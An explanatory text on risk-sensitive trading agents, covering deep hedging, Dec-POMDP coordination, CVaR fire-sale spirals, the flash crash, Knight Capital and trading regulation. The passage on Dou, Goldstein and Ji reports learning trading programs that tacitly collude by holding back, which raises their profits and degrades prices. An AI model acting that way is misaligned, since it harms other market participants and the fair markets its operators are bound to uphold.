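Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, trained agents to minimise daily losses when hedging call options they owned. The agents learned to hedge less than the textbook formula recommends. Volatility usually rises when the index falls, which supports the price of a call, so a smaller hedge is enough. The spread of bad outcomes fell significantly in seven of the nine years from 2015 to 2023. But in 2022 the index fell 20% and volatility gave the call's price little support. On days when the index and the option both fell, the agent's hedge recovered 92% of the average loss on the option, compared with 101% for the textbook hedge.

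If many banks trained similar networks on the same history, they would probably learn the same correction and lose money in the same year. None of these tests could show what would happen next, because the agent's trades did not affect prices. Cherrat and colleagues assume this explicitly, and an agent that trades against recorded prices cannot change them. Buehler and colleagues' framework allows for the effect of trades on prices, but their experiments leave this effect out.

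### Several agents with one goal

When agents work towards a shared goal, like the desks of one bank or the drones in a fleet, the standard model is a *decentralised POMDP* (Dec-POMDP). It has one set of states and one shared cost function, but each agent has its own actions and observations. The next state and the agents' next observations depend on the actions of all the agents. Each agent must choose its actions using only its own past actions and observations.

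Each agent's best action now also depends on what the other agents have seen and will therefore do, so a belief about the state is no longer enough. In 2002, Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved that finding an optimal joint policy over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. This rules out a fast algorithm for the joint problem, whereas one for ordinary POMDPs is only unlikely. With two agents, the 14 million four-step plans in the earlier example would become more than 200 trillion pairs of plans.

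Most practical methods therefore improve one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed, which can leave the group with a poor joint policy. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate this with a game for two agents. Here are their rewards converted to costs:

| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
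|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses A | 4 | 16 |
| First agent chooses B | 16 | 0 |

Both agents start by choosing A 90% of the time. For the first agent, the expected cost is then 5.2 for A and 14.4 for B, so it settles on A. The second agent does the same. Each then has a cost of 4, and neither can lower it by switching to B alone.

Sinha and colleagues avoid this by making the search *risk-seeking* at first. They use entropic risk with a negative θ, which gives the best outcomes extra weight. At θ = −1, A scores 4.1 and B scores 2.3, so the first agent switches to B, the second follows, and the cost falls to 0. The algorithm gradually moves θ to zero, so it ends by minimising the ordinary expected cost.

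On a benchmark in which two robots push boxes for ten steps, the full method scored a reward of 224, compared with 56 without the risk-seeking part. It does worse when agents need more memory than it gives them. In a two-agent version of the tiger problem with 100 steps, it scored 120, while the best known method scored 171.

The risk-seeking happens only in the computer's search, where a failed attempt at coordination harms nobody. If an agent behaved this way in the world, with a partner that actually chose A 90% of the time, its expected cost would rise from 5.2 to 14.4. Greenberg and colleagues' training method also starts with less caution than the finished policy should have.

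Competing traders do not form a Dec-POMDP, because each has its own cost function. No single policy is optimal for all of them, and each trader's best policy depends on the others' policies.

### Ten cautious sellers

Suppose ten trading agents each hold 100 units of an asset. Each agent estimates its tail loss, the average over its worst outcomes, at 10 per unit and must keep the total at or below 1,000. Bad news then raises the estimate to 12.5 per unit, so each agent may hold only 80 units and sells 20. Suppose also that every 100 units sold lower the price by 2, which raises the estimated tail loss by 1 per unit because the agents estimate risk from recent price movements.

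| Round | Tail loss per unit | Units each agent may hold | Units the ten agents sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 80 | 200 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 69 | 110 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 64 | 49 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 62 | 19 |
| When selling stops | 16.4 | 61 | 390 in total |

The agents sell almost twice as many units as the news alone required. The price falls by about 8, and each agent loses about 630 from the selling. Some of this money goes to the buyers if the price later recovers, but that does not help an agent that has already gone bankrupt. A single agent following the same rule in a market of this size would have stopped at 79 units, with little effect on anyone else.

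Every agent obeyed its limit throughout. CVaR's coherence does not prevent the spiral, because subadditivity applies to positions whose possible losses are fixed in advance, and here the selling changes those losses. If each agent's limit also fell by the amount the agent had lost, from 1,000 to about 370, the agent could hold only 23 units at the new level of risk, and the selling would start again.

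Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, call this kind of danger *endogenous* because the system itself produces it. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway on its opening day in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further, so thousands of people ended up walking in step. Later tests found that the sway grew only slightly as the number of walkers rose to 156, then increased sharply when ten more joined.

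One financial example is the stock market crash of October 1987. Funds with about $100 billion, roughly 3% of the market's value, were following *portfolio insurance*, a strategy that limits losses by selling as prices fall. The market fell by about 10% in the three days before the weekend. The funds' formulas called for $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold only $4 billion, leaving a large backlog when trading opened on Monday. A network that hedges options can create the same selling pressure, since hedging some option positions requires selling as prices fall.

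Lenders can add to the selling. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2007) models traders who borrow to buy assets and must put up some of their own money, the *margin*. Lenders set the margin to cover the position's VaR. When prices swing, lenders may demand more margin, which forces traders to sell and makes prices swing further. In October 1987, the margin on one futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. A second spiral begins when falling prices reduce the traders' own capital, and the two spirals reinforce each other.

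*Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001) found in simulations that widespread value-at-risk (VaR) limits led to lower prices, deeper and longer slumps, and more volatility. These studies provide a convincing mechanism and historical cases that fit it, but they do not measure how much risk limits contributed to any particular crash.

### Would a better model help?

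Supporters of risk limits can reply that without them, traders might borrow more in good times and fail in larger numbers later. The spiral also depends on many traders holding similar positions. Danielsson and Shin agree that treating risk as coming from outside the market is reasonable when traders hold varied positions and follow different strategies. Brunnermeier and Pedersen find that margins can calm a market if lenders know that a price drop is temporary. A temporarily cheap asset has less room to fall, so lenders can require less margin.

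Danielsson and Shin recommend that stress tests include the reactions of other traders. In the example, a test that raised the tail loss from 10 to 12.5 would leave out the further rise to 16.4. In POMDP terms, the hidden state should include the other agents' positions and limits, and the transition model should include their reactions.

Accounting for other agents' selling makes an agent's forecast more accurate, but it may not calm the market. An agent that expects the others to sell has a reason to sell first, while the price is still close to 100 rather than 92. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares such a rush with events in August 2007, when many funds with similar stock-picking formulas lost money within days.

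A reserve works better if most traders keep one. If all ten agents had held 80 units from the start, the bad news would not have forced any sales. If only one had done so, selling by the other nine would still have forced it to cut its holding to 62 units. A careful agent therefore gains little unless a regulator or exchange requires the others to keep a reserve too.

Authorities can also relax a limit during a crisis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British regulators suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. Such relief prevents forced sales, but traders who expect it have less reason to keep a reserve.

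### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traces much of the fall to one large hedge. At 2:32 pm, a fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program targeted a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

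High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If each contract it sold led to six trades, including the original sale, this feedback would have more than doubled its rate of selling. With more than eleven trades per contract, the rate would have kept growing. The program used volume to judge how much the market could absorb, but its own contracts were producing part of that volume.

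The futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Many automated systems that normally offer to buy and sell stopped when prices moved too sharply. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it removed buyers when they were most needed. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from those moments earlier. The futures began to recover after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

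A lower α would not have changed the fund's selling unless its model had included the effect of its own sales. Later evidence also complicates the official account. In 2016 the London trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and *spoofing* (placing orders with the intention of cancelling them), and prosecutors said he had spoofed on the day of the crash. Traders can therefore use an order book to mislead an agent deliberately, which is not a risk with smoke or a noisy blood test.

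Knight Capital lost money for a different reason. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician installed new software on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. On 1 August 2012, a setting in the new software activated an old, unused function on that server, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered when they had been filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

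A model of share prices would have assigned no probability to this event, so lowering α would not have helped. Knight's staff made the problem worse when they removed the new software from the seven correct servers, because orders then activated the old function on those as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. A fixed limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the loss even if nobody knew its cause. One of the accounts involved had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to automatic controls on the firm's overall exposure.

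### Programs that learn to hold back

Trading agents can also harm a market without causing a crash. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated traders that have private information and learn by trial and error. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, which raised their profits and made prices less informative.

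Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways that trading programs can learn to collude. In some markets, the programs learn to respond to signs of aggressive trading by trading aggressively, so each has a reason to hold back. In noisier markets, a program may permanently abandon an aggressive strategy after unlucky results. If all the programs learn this way, they all end up trading cautiously. Training with CVaR would give unlucky results even more weight, so it could plausibly make this second form of collusion more common. A low CVaR would not reveal the harm in either case, because other traders bear the cost.

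In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira warns that traders based on language models could also act alike if many receive similar instructions. He let such models trade with each other in a simulated stock market. The models followed the strategies in their instructions, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. *MultiHedge* (2026) describes a hedging system that combines a language model with a memory of past episodes, treats the market's regime and volatility as hidden, and keeps the portfolio within fixed bounds.

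In the autumn of 2025, Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After about two and a half weeks, two had made a profit and four had lost between roughly 30% and 63%. Losses of this size show why an agent instructed to manage risk also needs a limit it cannot override. However, a single short contest can't separate skill from luck, and newer models have since replaced all six.

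### What the rules require

The main trading rules do not specify which objective an algorithm must use. SEC Rule 15c3-5, which was already in force when Knight failed, requires brokers with direct access to a market to check orders before they reach it. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or duplication suggests a mistake. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under this rule.

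The European Union's standard for algorithmic trading firms, RTS 6, requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Firms must also have a *kill switch* that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders. These controls work whatever the algorithm's objective is. However, a kill switch does not sell what the firm has already bought, and if many firms use theirs at once, buyers may disappear as they did in the 2010 flash crash. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to test that their algorithms do not contribute to disorderly trading. Exchanges can pause trading for everyone at once, so that no firm gains by leaving first.

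The Basel Committee's rule for how much capital banks need for their trading replaces VaR at α = 0.01 with CVaR, under the name *expected shortfall*, at α = 0.025. For a normal distribution, the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The new measure is higher when large losses are more common than a normal distribution implies. A trading agent that minimises CVaR is not enough to satisfy the rule, which applies to the bank's combined positions and requires the bank to test its models against actual results.

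The Basel rule also requires banks to calibrate expected shortfall to a period of severe market stress, not just to recent prices. This calibration makes the requirement less sensitive to a sudden rise in volatility and works like the reserve in the example. If the ten agents had used a past crisis with a tail loss of 12.5 per unit, each would have held 80 units from the start. A shock worse than the chosen crisis could still force them to sell together.
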